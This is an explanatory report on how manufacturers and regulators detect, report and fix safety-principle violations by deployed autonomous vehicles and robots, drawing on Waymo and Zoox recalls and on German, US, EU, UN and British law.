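# Manufacturer monitoring of deployed autonomous machines for violations of safety principles

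## What does it mean to monitor a machine after it has been deployed?

On January 12, 2026, a driverless Waymo car broke Texas law by passing a stopped school bus that was loading pupils in Austin, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car did not crash or injure anyone, so Waymo, which built the driving system, would know of the violation only if it had some way to detect it.

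Monitoring a machine after deployment means collecting evidence of how it behaves among the public, comparing that behaviour with the standards under which it came to market, and acting on the differences. The machines discussed here are autonomous. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous places, distinguishes automatic systems, which react to inputs in pre-programmed ways, from autonomous ones, which choose between courses of action. An automatic vacuum cleaner follows the same path around a room every time, while an autonomous one might put off the cleaning because someone in the house is asleep. That freedom to choose makes the machines useful, but it also makes their behaviour hard to predict in full from the design.

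The manufacturer is the company that builds the machine or its autonomous system and is responsible for the design. The car in Austin was a Jaguar, but Waymo counts as the manufacturer here because it built the system that drove the car. The operator is the company or person that runs the machine day to day. Waymo also operates its cars, whereas a hospital usually operates a surgical robot made by another company. British law has its own names for these roles. Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets* explains that an "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for the driving system and its continuing compliance, while a licensed operator has separate duties on journeys where nobody needs to be ready to take over. The regulator is the public authority that approves machines for use or polices them afterwards, such as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration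 (NHTSA) in the United States.

A safety principle is a general statement of how a machine should behave, such as "interact safely with vulnerable road users". A violation is behaviour that breaks a safety principle, whether or not anyone is harmed.

### Violations, accidents, faults and defects

The last clause of that definition separates a violation from an accident. Between August and December 2025, the robotaxi company Zoox found 62 violations in which its vehicles had crossed a lane line unnecessarily at or near an intersection. Zoox told the regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) that it knew of no resulting collisions. An accident can also happen without a violation by the driverless car, as when someone runs into the back of it while it waits properly at a red light. Accident counts are therefore a poor substitute for violation counts, although they are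 much easier to obtain.

A machine can violate a safety principle without having a component fault, such as a dead camera or a loose sensor mounting. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), one of its empty cars came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in April 2026, detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The car responded wrongly to a hazard it had detected, so a hardware self-test would presumably have found nothing.

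In law, a defect is a property of a product rather than an event. When a US manufacturer concludes that its vehicles or their software contain a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA and fix the problem. This is a recall even if the fix is new software and no vehicle returns to a workshop. A single Zoox vehicle crossing a lane line was a violation, and sixteen weeks later Zoox made a defect determination when it concluded that the software on 332 vehicles was prone to such crossings.

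Before Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 over how its cars behaved around school buses, its Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass such buses illegally, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). That rate is relevant to how much risk the behaviour adds to the road, though not to whether a particular car broke the law. The regulator also does not have to wait for injuries before acting. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened its inquiry, described the problem as traffic safety violations. In a letter about the same inquiry, NHTSA explained that it was concerned because such driving may increase the risk of a crash.

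### What safety principles look like

The most developed current example is British. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened on 17 June 2026, contains a draft Statement of Safety Principles, which ministers will have to weigh when they decide whether to authorise a vehicle. Under its ten principles, self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code, the official British guide for road users;
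2. keep control of the vehicle at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively;
4. adapt their driving to road and weather conditions;
5. behave predictably, and signal their intentions clearly;
6. improve road safety for all, with no disproportionate rise in risk for any group;
7. interact safely with all road users, above all those most at risk in a collision;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
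9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design;
10. take account of the particular territory where they operate.

All ten share one benchmark, the "careful and competent" human driver. The Department for Transport considers this a higher bar than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or capable but careless. It chose to describe behaviour partly because people in its workshops readily listed what a careful driver does and rarely talked in statistics. It also considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out because British deployments are too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Collision figures also arrive too late to help at authorisation.

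The draft statement of safety principles may still change. The Department for Transport planned to put a final version before Parliament in 2027, according to its *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). After the consultation closed, the technology trade association techUK backed the behavioural approach in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026), but asked the department to judge classes of behaviour proportionately and in context. Judging behaviour this way would leave room to argue over whether any single event was a violation.

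The ten principles differ in what a monitor must examine. A car can violate the first or the eighth in a few seconds, in front of witnesses. The sixth rules out a disproportionate rise in risk for cyclists, which will show only in figures from many vehicles. The tenth is largely about design, including whether the human driving data used in a safety comparison came from similar places.

An older British list instead addresses the people who design and operate robots. In September 2010 two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, brought together specialists in robotics, law, the arts and social science, who drew up the five rules in EPSRC's *Principles of robotics*. Designers should not make robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security. Those who design and operate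 robots should make them comply, as far as practicable, with existing law and rights, including privacy. The design process should assure safety and security. It should be clear that a robot is a machine, and nobody should design one to deceive and exploit vulnerable users. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The group deliberately addressed the EPSRC principles to people. It thought Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics were wrong to instruct robots as if they were persons, because the proper subjects of any law are the humans who design and use robots. An inspector could check much of the EPSRC list by reading design documents and sales material, without seeing the robot move. Most of the British draft road principles, by contrast, require a record of what the vehicle did as evidence. The two lists are more alike on responsibility than they look,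 since the road principles also make a company, as the regulated body, answer for compliance.

### On-board monitors and fleet monitoring

An on-board monitor is software in the machine that checks its behaviour as it acts. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* calls this runtime monitoring if the software only observes, and runtime enforcement if it can also step in. The check can be broad, such as whether a robot is under a safe speed, or it can apply to one component, such as keeping a machine-learning model's output within safe limits. Where such a model is too complex to analyse directly, the white paper recommends placing a "governor" between it and the parts that move the machine. The governor, which is simple enough for engineers to analyse, allows or blocks each action the model proposes.

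Fleet monitoring means collecting and analysing data from many deployed machines to find violations and trends. It detects events too late to stop them, but it lets the manufacturer compare them. A single lane crossing may have a good explanation, such as a van blocking the lane. The manufacturer has to search across the fleet to find that vehicles keep crossing lanes at intersections for no good reason.

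On-board monitoring and later analysis also fail differently. An on-board monitor usually has only the machine's own perception to rely on, so if the software mislabels a vehicle ahead, a check that uses the label will approve the wrong manoeuvre. Mislabelled double-parked vehicles were among the causes that Zoox gave for its lane crossings. Analysts working afterwards can examine the recording themselves, provided that the machine kept one.

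In a good design, the first kind of monitoring informs the second. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) argues that a machine in service must keep checking whether it meets its safety requirements and must log every violation, because a violation can invalidate the safety case on which its release depended. A safety case is the structured argument and evidence that a system is acceptably safe.

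### One event through the loop

Monitoring is a loop. The machine records its behaviour and uploads the record, and the manufacturer reviews it, decides what to do, makes any needed fix, and checks whether the fix worked. The Zoox lane crossings illustrate most of these steps.

The behaviour occurred on August 26, 2025, when a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped for a time in front of oncoming traffic. The next stage is recording and upload. A machine generally cannot upload everything its sensors capture, so its makers program triggers, which are conditions that make it save or upload the data around an event. Zoox's chronology for NHTSA omits this stage and goes straight to the review, in which the company analysed the event for its root cause.

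Zoox then widened the review, searching its field data for similar crossings until December 5, and found the 62 instances. The causes were the mislabelled vehicles, unexpected changes of route and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. On November 7, during the search, Zoox released a software update that dealt with some of the events. It kept monitoring, and between December 8 and 18 it developed and verified a second update for further causes. Its Safety Committee decided on a recall on December 16, and the new software reached every vehicle in use on public roads on December 19.

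Zoox's decision and fix overlapped, and it went through the loop more than once. This account comes from Zoox itself, and the actual number of instances may differ from the 62 its search found. Zoox's position was also easier because it alone owned, operated and controlled every affected vehicle. It had no customers to ask before reading the data or changing the software.

A manufacturer can fix a problem without writing new code. On the day of the flooded-road event, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive. The final remedy was still in development when NHTSA received the recall report.

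Checking whether a fix worked is the step a manufacturer can most easily neglect, because the recall is formally complete by then. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether Waymo's school bus fix had worked, because most of the incidents under review came after the company had reported the update fully deployed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

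### Why testing before release leaves a remainder

Finding all of this before deployment would be simpler, but it is difficult, partly because testing covers far fewer miles than a deployed fleet drives. If some awkward situation arises at random, on average once in a million miles, a manufacturer that tests for 500,000 miles has a chance of e^(−0.5), or about 61%, of never meeting it. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, will meet it about every three days on average.

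Some situations are much rarer than that. In June 2026 an empty Zoox vehicle drove into an active fire scene that was obscured by heavy smoke and not yet coned off. It braked hard, stopped, and reversed out under guidance from remote staff. Zoox searched its data for similar events and found none, as it reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), but it recalled the software because of that one event.

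More test miles would help with rare cases, but they would not fix a second problem. Developers often assume that the data for training, testing and use all come from the same distribution. Hodge and colleagues picture the world as a large region containing a smaller one, the operational design domain, which covers the conditions that engineers designed the system for and claim it is safe in. Within that domain is the part that the trained model has actually learnt, and this part has gaps. For a traffic-sign detector built for the European market, a Chinese sign falls outside the domain. A rare European sign falls inside it, but the model may not have learnt it from the few training images that showed it. The model may have failed to learn a third sign because the engineers chose the training settings with the best overall score, and those settings happened to work poorly for that sign. If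 the test images come from the same collection as the training images, the tests will tend not to reveal these gaps.

A machine's surroundings also change after release. Hodge and colleagues write x for an input and y for its correct label. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same, as when a vision model trained on daytime images has to work at night. Fog thicker than the designers' worst case can also cause a covariate shift, as can a sensor mounting that loosens with age. In a concept shift, p(x) stays the same while p(y|x) changes, as would happen if a new law changed the meaning of a road marking. Roadworks can alter a familiar road overnight, and Waymo has had to recall software over driving at speed through freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

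Software updates also change the machine after deployment. Waymo's cars had long used a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles, apparently without trouble around school buses. A software release on August 20, 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behavior. According to NHTSA, the new predictions led the system to treat a waiting Waymo car as blocking a school bus, and the older feature then moved the car on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Tests of the earlier software could not have found this fault, because it arose from the combination of the older feature and the new predictions.

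Finally, people put machines to uses that nobody tested. The commentary on the EPSRC rules warned in 2010 that users may make robots do things their designers did not foresee. Hodge and colleagues give the examples of a car designed for American roads but imported to Britain, and a hospital robot that moves from working with staff to working with patients. Waymo and Zoox own their fleets, so they can largely prevent such changes. A company that sells its robots may not learn of the change unless the buyer mentions it or the robot's data show it.

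## Must a manufacturer look for violations, or only act on those it learns of?

A company that sells robots to hospitals or households may hear nothing about a machine for years, either because it behaves well or because nobody has complained. If the company has a detection duty, it must look for violations anyway. A reporting duty requires it only to tell an authority, within a set time, about specified events it already knows about.

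Product law also contains intermediate duties, such as a duty to investigate complaints. To classify a duty, suppose that no complaint, accident report or news story ever reaches the company, and that it does nothing. If the company has still breached the duty, the duty requires it to look for violations; otherwise, the company only has to respond to those it learns of.

### Germany's duty to observe products

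German law requires manufacturers to look for problems with their products, although no statute says so explicitly. The Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, derived the duty from section 823(1) of the Civil Code, under which anyone who negligently injures another person's life, body, health or property must pay damages. Two of its leading decisions, from 1981, concerned a fungicide that had not changed since it was sold but no longer protected apple trees because the fungus had become resistant.

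Lawyers divide the duty into a passive and an active part. The passive part is to receive, record and evaluate complaints. The active part is to search for information that nobody has sent, for example in accident reports, product tests, technical literature and experience with competitors' similar products. How much a company must do depends on how serious the possible harm is and on what one can reasonably expect of the company.

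The Honda decision of 9 December 1986 extended the duty beyond the manufacturer's own product. A rider had died after his Honda motorcycle, fitted with another company's handlebar fairing, became unstable at high speed. The claim was that the combination was dangerous. The court held that a manufacturer may have to watch for dangers that arise when people combine its product with someone else's, and that its distribution company can owe the same duty. A robot maker is in a similar position when a customer fits another company's gripper to its robot arm, and it cannot assume that a robot that was safe when it left the factory needs no further attention.

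Motorcycles and fungicides of that period did not send data back to their manufacturers. A connected robot can record its own near misses, and because the German duty is one of reasonable care, easier access to this information should make it harder for a manufacturer to justify ignoring it. How far this reasoning extends is unsettled, and searching a whole fleet's recordings takes much more work than reading the trade press.

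A manufacturer that finds a danger may only have to warn users about it. In a 2008 decision on nursing beds, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that tort law did not generally oblige the manufacturer to retrofit the beds at its own expense if a warning would let users avoid the danger.

### The American duty to warn after sale

American law mostly requires a reaction. The main statement of the duty is section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of case law by the American Law Institute that state courts may follow but do not have to. A seller is liable for harm if it failed to give a warning after the sale that a reasonable seller would have given. A reasonable seller would warn if:

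1. it knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
2. it can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk;
3. it can get the warning to them effectively, and they can act on it;
4. the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

The phrase "reasonably should know" could support a duty to look, but the Institute's commentary reads it narrowly. According to the commentary, constantly monitoring products in the field is usually too burdensome, so the duty under section 10 typically arises when new information comes to the seller's attention. The commentary makes two exceptions. A seller with reasonable grounds to suspect a hidden risk may have to investigate, especially if the risk is grave, and courts have traditionally required makers of prescription drugs and devices to keep testing and monitoring.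 A company that makes warehouse robots and receives no information about a risk will therefore usually satisfy section 10 without monitoring them, but a German competitor that didn't monitor its robots would breach its duty.

The reasoning behind section 10 applies less well to a connected robot than to a ladder. A manufacturer that can update every robot overnight knows where its products are, can reach their owners, and may already receive data from the robots. Bryant Walker Smith argued in *Proximity-Driven Liability* (2014) that this growing closeness could significantly expand sellers' obligations after a sale. His argument is still a theory about how courts might rule, and *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems* (Smart, Grimm and Hartzog, 2021) lists it among the new theories of liability for such machines.

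### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act separates the two duties more clearly than tort law does. Article 72 requires detection and Article 73 requires reporting, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Both duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. For a robot, this will often be the manufacturer.

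Article 72, reproduced in full in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, requires the provider to set up and document a post-market monitoring system. The monitoring system must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse relevant data on how the AI performs throughout its lifetime. The data may come from deployers (the Act's term for organisations that use such systems) or from other sources. They must let the provider evaluate whether the AI still complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the AI interacts with other AI systems, which is close to the problem in the Honda case.

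A provider that waits for complaints would break Article 72, but it is much less clear how hard a provider must look for violations. The effort has to be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and the Article sets no sampling rate or minimum share of violations to find. The European Commission was originally supposed to set the contents of every monitoring plan in a binding template. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, partly to let providers tailor monitoring to their own organisations. So two makers of similar machines could write very different plans and both claim to comply.

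Article 73 begins with a "serious incident". The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

"Indirectly" covers cases where an AI contributes to harm through a person's actions, as when a technician follows a system's wrong advice and someone else gets hurt.

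The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the AI and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It cannot investigate indefinitely before reporting, because outer limits run from the day it becomes aware of the incident. These range from two to fifteen days, as the law firm Jones Walker (2025) notes: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and for widespread infringements, ten for a death, and fifteen for other cases. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link. It may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the AI in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This could be difficult for a company used to releasing software fixes within hours.

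The European Commission describes early detection of risks as one aim of Article 73, and the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists early warning for authorities among its purposes. The warning is early for the authorities, but by the time they receive it, the incident has already happened and the provider has learned of it, either through its own monitoring or from someone else. The Act requires deployers to inform providers of serious incidents, which makes Article 73 less dependent on Article 72 than it would otherwise be, although deployers can only report incidents they notice.

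### Which machines the Act covers, and from when

Hardly any robot in use today falls under these two Articles. The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the requirements for those systems, until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union did not postpone the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected the Commission's final guidance on serious incidents to apply from the same date. Since both Articles concern only high-risk systems, they appear to have no practical effect until the classification rules start.

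Even after 2028, Articles 72 and 73 will not apply directly to many robots. Annex I of the Act divides regulated products into two lists, Section A and Section B. AI in Section A products can come under the Act's full set of duties. Only a few provisions apply to Section B products, and Articles 72 and 73 are not among them. Cars have been in Section B from the start and have their own monitoring rules. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, including most industrial robots and many household ones.

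The Commission must now add health and safety requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation that reflect Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A maker of factory robots can therefore expect a similarly strong monitoring duty, but it has not been written yet. Medical devices stay in Section A, so a maker of surgical robots may build the AI Act's monitoring into the system that medical device law already requires.

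AI in a Section A product is high-risk only if the product needs a third-party safety assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. The Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude AI that serves only convenience or performance optimisation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that stops a delivery robot from hitting people would be a safety component, but software that chooses an efficient route for it probably would not.

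Finally, the Act has a grace period for designs already on sale. If a company lawfully markets the first unit of a model before the relevant date, later units are also exempt from the new duties unless the design changes significantly. A company could still sell a robot model launched in spring 2028 to new customers in 2031 without any monitoring duty under the Act. It will be hard to decide when a software update counts as a significant change of design. A company that treats every update as minor could keep a model outside the Act for years, even though the school bus case in the first section involved such an update.

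Two other EU laws add less. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires machines whose control software evolves in use to record data about their safety decisions. The data must be kept for a year in case an authority wants to check conformity, but a manufacturer could meet this requirement without ever reading it. The General Product Safety Regulation covers consumer products where no more specific safety law does. Manufacturers must investigate the complaints and accident information they receive and notify authorities of accidents they know to have caused death or serious harm to health, but neither duty requires them to look for problems.

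### Liability for what the manufacturer could have fixed

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) governs who pays after harm has occurred. It covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. A person who suffers injury, property damage or loss of data can claim compensation without proving negligence if the product was defective and caused the harm.

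A manufacturer could traditionally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. The new directive restricts this defence where the product remains within the manufacturer's control, which includes being able to supply software updates. While it has that control, the manufacturer is also liable for defects caused by its software, by an update, or by the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, although the directive does not require it to supply updates.

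The directive also retains a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered. The test is the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge up to the end of the manufacturer's control, not what the company itself knew. Ignorance is therefore a poor defence if others could have discovered the danger. This gives a prudent company reason to look for defects, although the directive does not require it to.

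The other change concerns evidence. Once a claimant has shown enough to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes this if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. This might apply to a robot that lacked a legally required logging function. Claimants are likely to seek monitoring records, which gives a company some reason not to create them.

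### Should monitoring protect a manufacturer from liability?

In *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, Rachum-Twaig proposes rewarding companies for looking for violations. He notes that negligence law depends on foresight, while robots that learn can behave in ways that even their designers cannot foresee or explain. But he argues that designers are still well placed to notice when something goes wrong. He would therefore set a standard of care in advance that requires them to monitor the robot, build in an emergency stop, and keep supporting and patching it.

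A company that failed these duties would be presumed negligent if the robot caused harm. If the company met them, product liability doctrine would no longer apply, and the claimant would have to prove ordinary negligence. Rachum-Twaig calls this a quasi-safe harbour, since the company could still be sued for negligence and its monitoring records might make negligence easier to prove.

He suggests monitoring robots with anomaly detection, a technique from cyber security in which software learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm when something departs from it. One advantage is that nobody needs to understand why the robot did what it did. An alarm would create a duty to inform potential victims, which he compares to the duty in section 10 of the Restatement. It could also lead to a duty to recall and patch robots, although he warns that a fault in one robot may be a poor guide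 to faults in others if each has learned from different experiences after sale.

One objection is that such a duty is either too vague or too costly. It is vague because unexpected behaviour is not always wrong, since a robot might take an unusual route for a good reason. And if a fleet of identical robots all made the same mistake, a monitor trained on their usual behaviour could treat it as normal. If courts have to decide case by case which anomalies the company should have caught, they face the same problem that the proposal was meant to avoid. Rachum-Twaig himself argues that determining the right standard of care for AI would be very costly for courts.

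A legislator could make the duty precise, for instance by requiring a person to review every alarm, but this would make it expensive. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each raise one alarm a day produces 365,000 alarms a year. The American Law Institute rejected a general monitoring duty in its commentary because of the burden. Monitoring household robots also raises a privacy problem. Rachum-Twaig proposes anonymising the data or monitoring at a level that exposes no readable personal information, but to know whether a robot endangered a child, an analyst may need to see the child.

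The objection from cost seems weaker than the objection from vagueness. Lawmakers can match the burden to the risk, as Article 72 does, and companies that already upload data from their machines have paid part of the cost. Vagueness is harder to fix because that requires defining a violation in terms that both a court and an engineer can apply.

Smart and colleagues try to make fault more concrete by asking whether developers, sellers and users tested the machine and taught each other its limits. They discuss a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that sucked in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor in 2015. Paramedics had to free her. The designers may never have considered people who sleep on floor mats, which is more common in Asia than in Europe or the Americas. Under their theory, this could be a failure to test or to warn. A court can describe either failure more easily than inadequate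 monitoring, but a company could avoid both by the day of sale without monitoring the machine afterward.

Another option is to hold the company liable regardless of how hard it looked for violations. The central difficulty in *Liability for robots I* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) is a "design limitation", where a robot misbehaves in circumstances that nobody foresaw, such as an unusually slippery stretch of road. Ordinary product liability would not treat the missing information about that road as a defect. The companion paper, *Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021), therefore proposes that the manufacturer pay whenever the operator and the victim were both careful, whether or not the robot had a defect.

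Their model writes the social cost of a robot's activity as

(wz/r) · p(x, y) · L + wx + zy + r

The activity levels of the operator and the victim are w and z, the care they take is x and y, p is the probability of an accident, L is the loss and r is the manufacturer's spending on safer technology. With the other variables fixed, the cost is lowest when r = √(wzpL). A manufacturer that must pay for the accidents bears the first and last terms of the sum, so it has reason to choose the same r without a court setting the amount. Monitoring would presumably be part of that spending. Guerra and colleagues designed the rule for robots with a human operator. For fully automated machines, it reduces to strict liability for the manufacturer, with a defence if the victim was careless.

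### When nobody gets hurt

Suppose the vacuum cleaner had approached the sleeping woman's hair and she had woken in time to move. The robot would have behaved just as badly, but nobody would have been hurt, and probably nobody would have complained. The rules that cover the machine would each treat this harmless violation differently.

| Rule | Must the company look? | Does the harmless violation count? |
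|---|---|---|
| German duty to observe | Yes, within reason | Yes, as a sign of danger |
| Section 10 of the US Restatement | Usually not | Only if it points to a substantial risk that the seller knows of or should know of |
| General Product Safety Regulation | No | The company must investigate if someone complains |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Yes | Yes, if it bears on compliance with the Act |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No | No, unless it breaches fundamental rights law |
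| Product Liability Directive | No | No |
| Rachum-Twaig's proposal | Yes | Yes, if the monitor would class it as an anomaly |

The table omits the residual liability rule that Guerra and colleagues propose because the rule does not require manufacturers to look for violations. Under their formula, a manufacturer pays nothing for a violation that causes no loss, and such a violation matters only as a warning of future accidents.

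The German duty covers the near miss, but nobody can sue over it. A court would consider the near miss only after a later sleeper had been hurt, and might then ask whether the manufacturer could have found the earlier event and acted. Rachum-Twaig's proposal has much the same limit, because it also depends on a claim for harm.

Article 72 is the only rule in the table that requires active monitoring and that a public authority could enforce before anyone is injured. But it requires the provider to check an AI system against the Act's requirements, not against a general principle such as "do not endanger people asleep on the floor". The provider has to connect the two, for example by listing contact with sleeping people as a hazard in its risk management. As machinery, the vacuum cleaner would not fall directly under Article 72. Whether its maker must look for near misses will depend on requirements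 the Commission has yet to write.

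## What must makers of self-driving vehicles monitor and report?

The AI Act leaves cars to separate vehicle legislation, which has much more detailed monitoring rules than any robot maker faces. In Europe, monitoring is a condition of approval, so a manufacturer that stops monitoring its vehicles risks losing the right to sell them. US federal law has no approval stage, and most of its reporting duties begin when a car crashes or the manufacturer concludes that its product is defective.

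### The new United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum in which governments agree vehicle standards, voted for two closely matched texts on automated driving systems. The first, UN Regulation No. 185, falls under a 1958 agreement. Under it, a national authority approves a type of vehicle before the manufacturer sells it, and other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the second is Global Technical Regulation No. 26. It falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, and it binds manufacturers only once a country writes it into national law.

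Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will count as adopted and take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027. In *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), Connected Automated Driving expected this to take about a month, which does not fit the procedure in the UN notice.

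This system relies heavily on monitoring. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A track test can show whether a car brakes in time for a dummy pedestrian, but it can't reproduce every junction in a city.

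Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), on the January draft of the twin text, and a summary of the June agreement by Japan's transport ministry, MLIT's *レベル３、４自動運転に関する国際基準* (2026), describe much the same sequence of duties:

1. The manufacturer sets up a safety management system, meaning the organisation and procedures by which it controls risk from development until long after sale. This system is subject to audit.
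2. It submits a safety case arguing that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.
3. It equips the vehicles to record safety-relevant data on how the system performs.
4. Once the vehicles are in use, it monitors how the system operates and tries to find and correct safety risks early.
5. It reports "critical" and "significant" occurrences to the authorities.

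Makers of self-driving vehicles must look for violations after sale, so a manufacturer that collected no data would breach this duty even if it never learned of an accident. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes this monitoring as closely linked to the safety case, which violations in service can invalidate.

Manufacturers keep considerable discretion over what to do with their findings. Under wording that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists among proposals for the official guidance, they would have to analyse every occurrence, but they would not always have to take corrective action, and they could close an occurrence without carrying out every action they had identified. Some discretion is necessary, because not every lane crossing requires a software change. But a company could also use it to close occurrences that form an awkward pattern, and an authority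 would have to reread the analysis to notice.

It is unclear whether a car that breaks a traffic rule without hitting anything has had a reportable occurrence. MLIT gives accidents and faults as examples of what manufacturers must report, so a report does not always require a crash. Under the regulation, automated cars are also expected to obey traffic rules, which is a reason to treat serious violations as significant. But neither MLIT nor Connected Automated Driving lists traffic violations as reportable, and a car that illegally passes a school bus may have no fault in the ordinary sense.

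The guidance covers reportable occurrences and is supposed to help with such questions, but it will arrive late. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), WP.29 may adopt it in March 2027, about two months after the regulation is due to start. The guidance cannot create new obligations, so it could clarify the list but not extend it. The European Commission submitted candidate amendments to the regulation's own provisions on safety management and monitoring on 2 October 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

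Countries also had to settle which authority would supervise a car approved in one country and driven in another. Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the powers of approval authorities would cover authorities in countries that receive a vehicle approved elsewhere. The UK's representative said it covered only the authority that granted the approval. Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) expects manufacturers to report to the authorities of the countries concerned, so a receiving country may learn of a problem but still depend on a foreign authority to act under that paragraph.

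### The European Union's existing rules

The EU set approval rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022, before the UN did, through Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426. The rules apply to vehicles including driverless shuttles in a fixed area, vehicles that run between two hubs, and cars that park themselves. According to its preamble, the regulation has to lay down a safety management system and specify which data from vehicles in use the manufacturer must report to the approval authorities.

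The manufacturer must have processes for collecting data from its vehicles and elsewhere, and must use them to monitor and analyse safety-relevant incidents. It then reports at three speeds:

- It notifies the authorities and the Commission of a critical occurrence without delay. This is a collision with the system engaged in which someone needs medical attention, an airbag deploys, or the physical damage exceeds a threshold.
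- It reports certain other occurrences within a month if it needs to remedy them.
- It reports once a year on the full list of occurrences.

The full list includes operation outside the design limits, failure to reach a safe stop when necessary, faults, tampering, and traffic scenarios the manufacturer had not foreseen. Most of these can happen without a collision. But breaking a traffic rule is not a separate category, and a car that illegally passes a school bus within its design limits and with all its parts working does not obviously fit any of the others.

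The annual report can still cover such violations, because in it the manufacturer has to show that the system meets the regulation's performance requirements, which include compliance with the traffic rules of the country where it operates. A manufacturer that knew its cars regularly passed stopped school buses could not honestly claim to meet them. If it had never looked, it could make the claim more easily, and the authority would have to judge whether the manufacturer's monitoring could have found the problem.

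### Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to regulating violations themselves. It defines a "traffic infraction" as something a vehicle does while driving itself that would be an offence if a human driver did it, or would make someone liable to a civil penalty charge. Driving through a red light on an empty road counts, even though nobody is hurt or inconvenienced.

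A car can still be fit for the road after a single infraction. To authorise a vehicle, the Secretary of State, the minister in charge of transport, must be satisfied that it can drive itself "safely and legally". The Act counts a vehicle as travelling legally if the risk that it will commit an infraction is acceptably low. If a fleet meets 100,000 red lights in a month and drives through two of them, it has committed two infractions but might still meet this standard, depending on what the minister regards as acceptable. Calculating the rate requires a count of all the red lights the fleet meets, as well as those it drives through.

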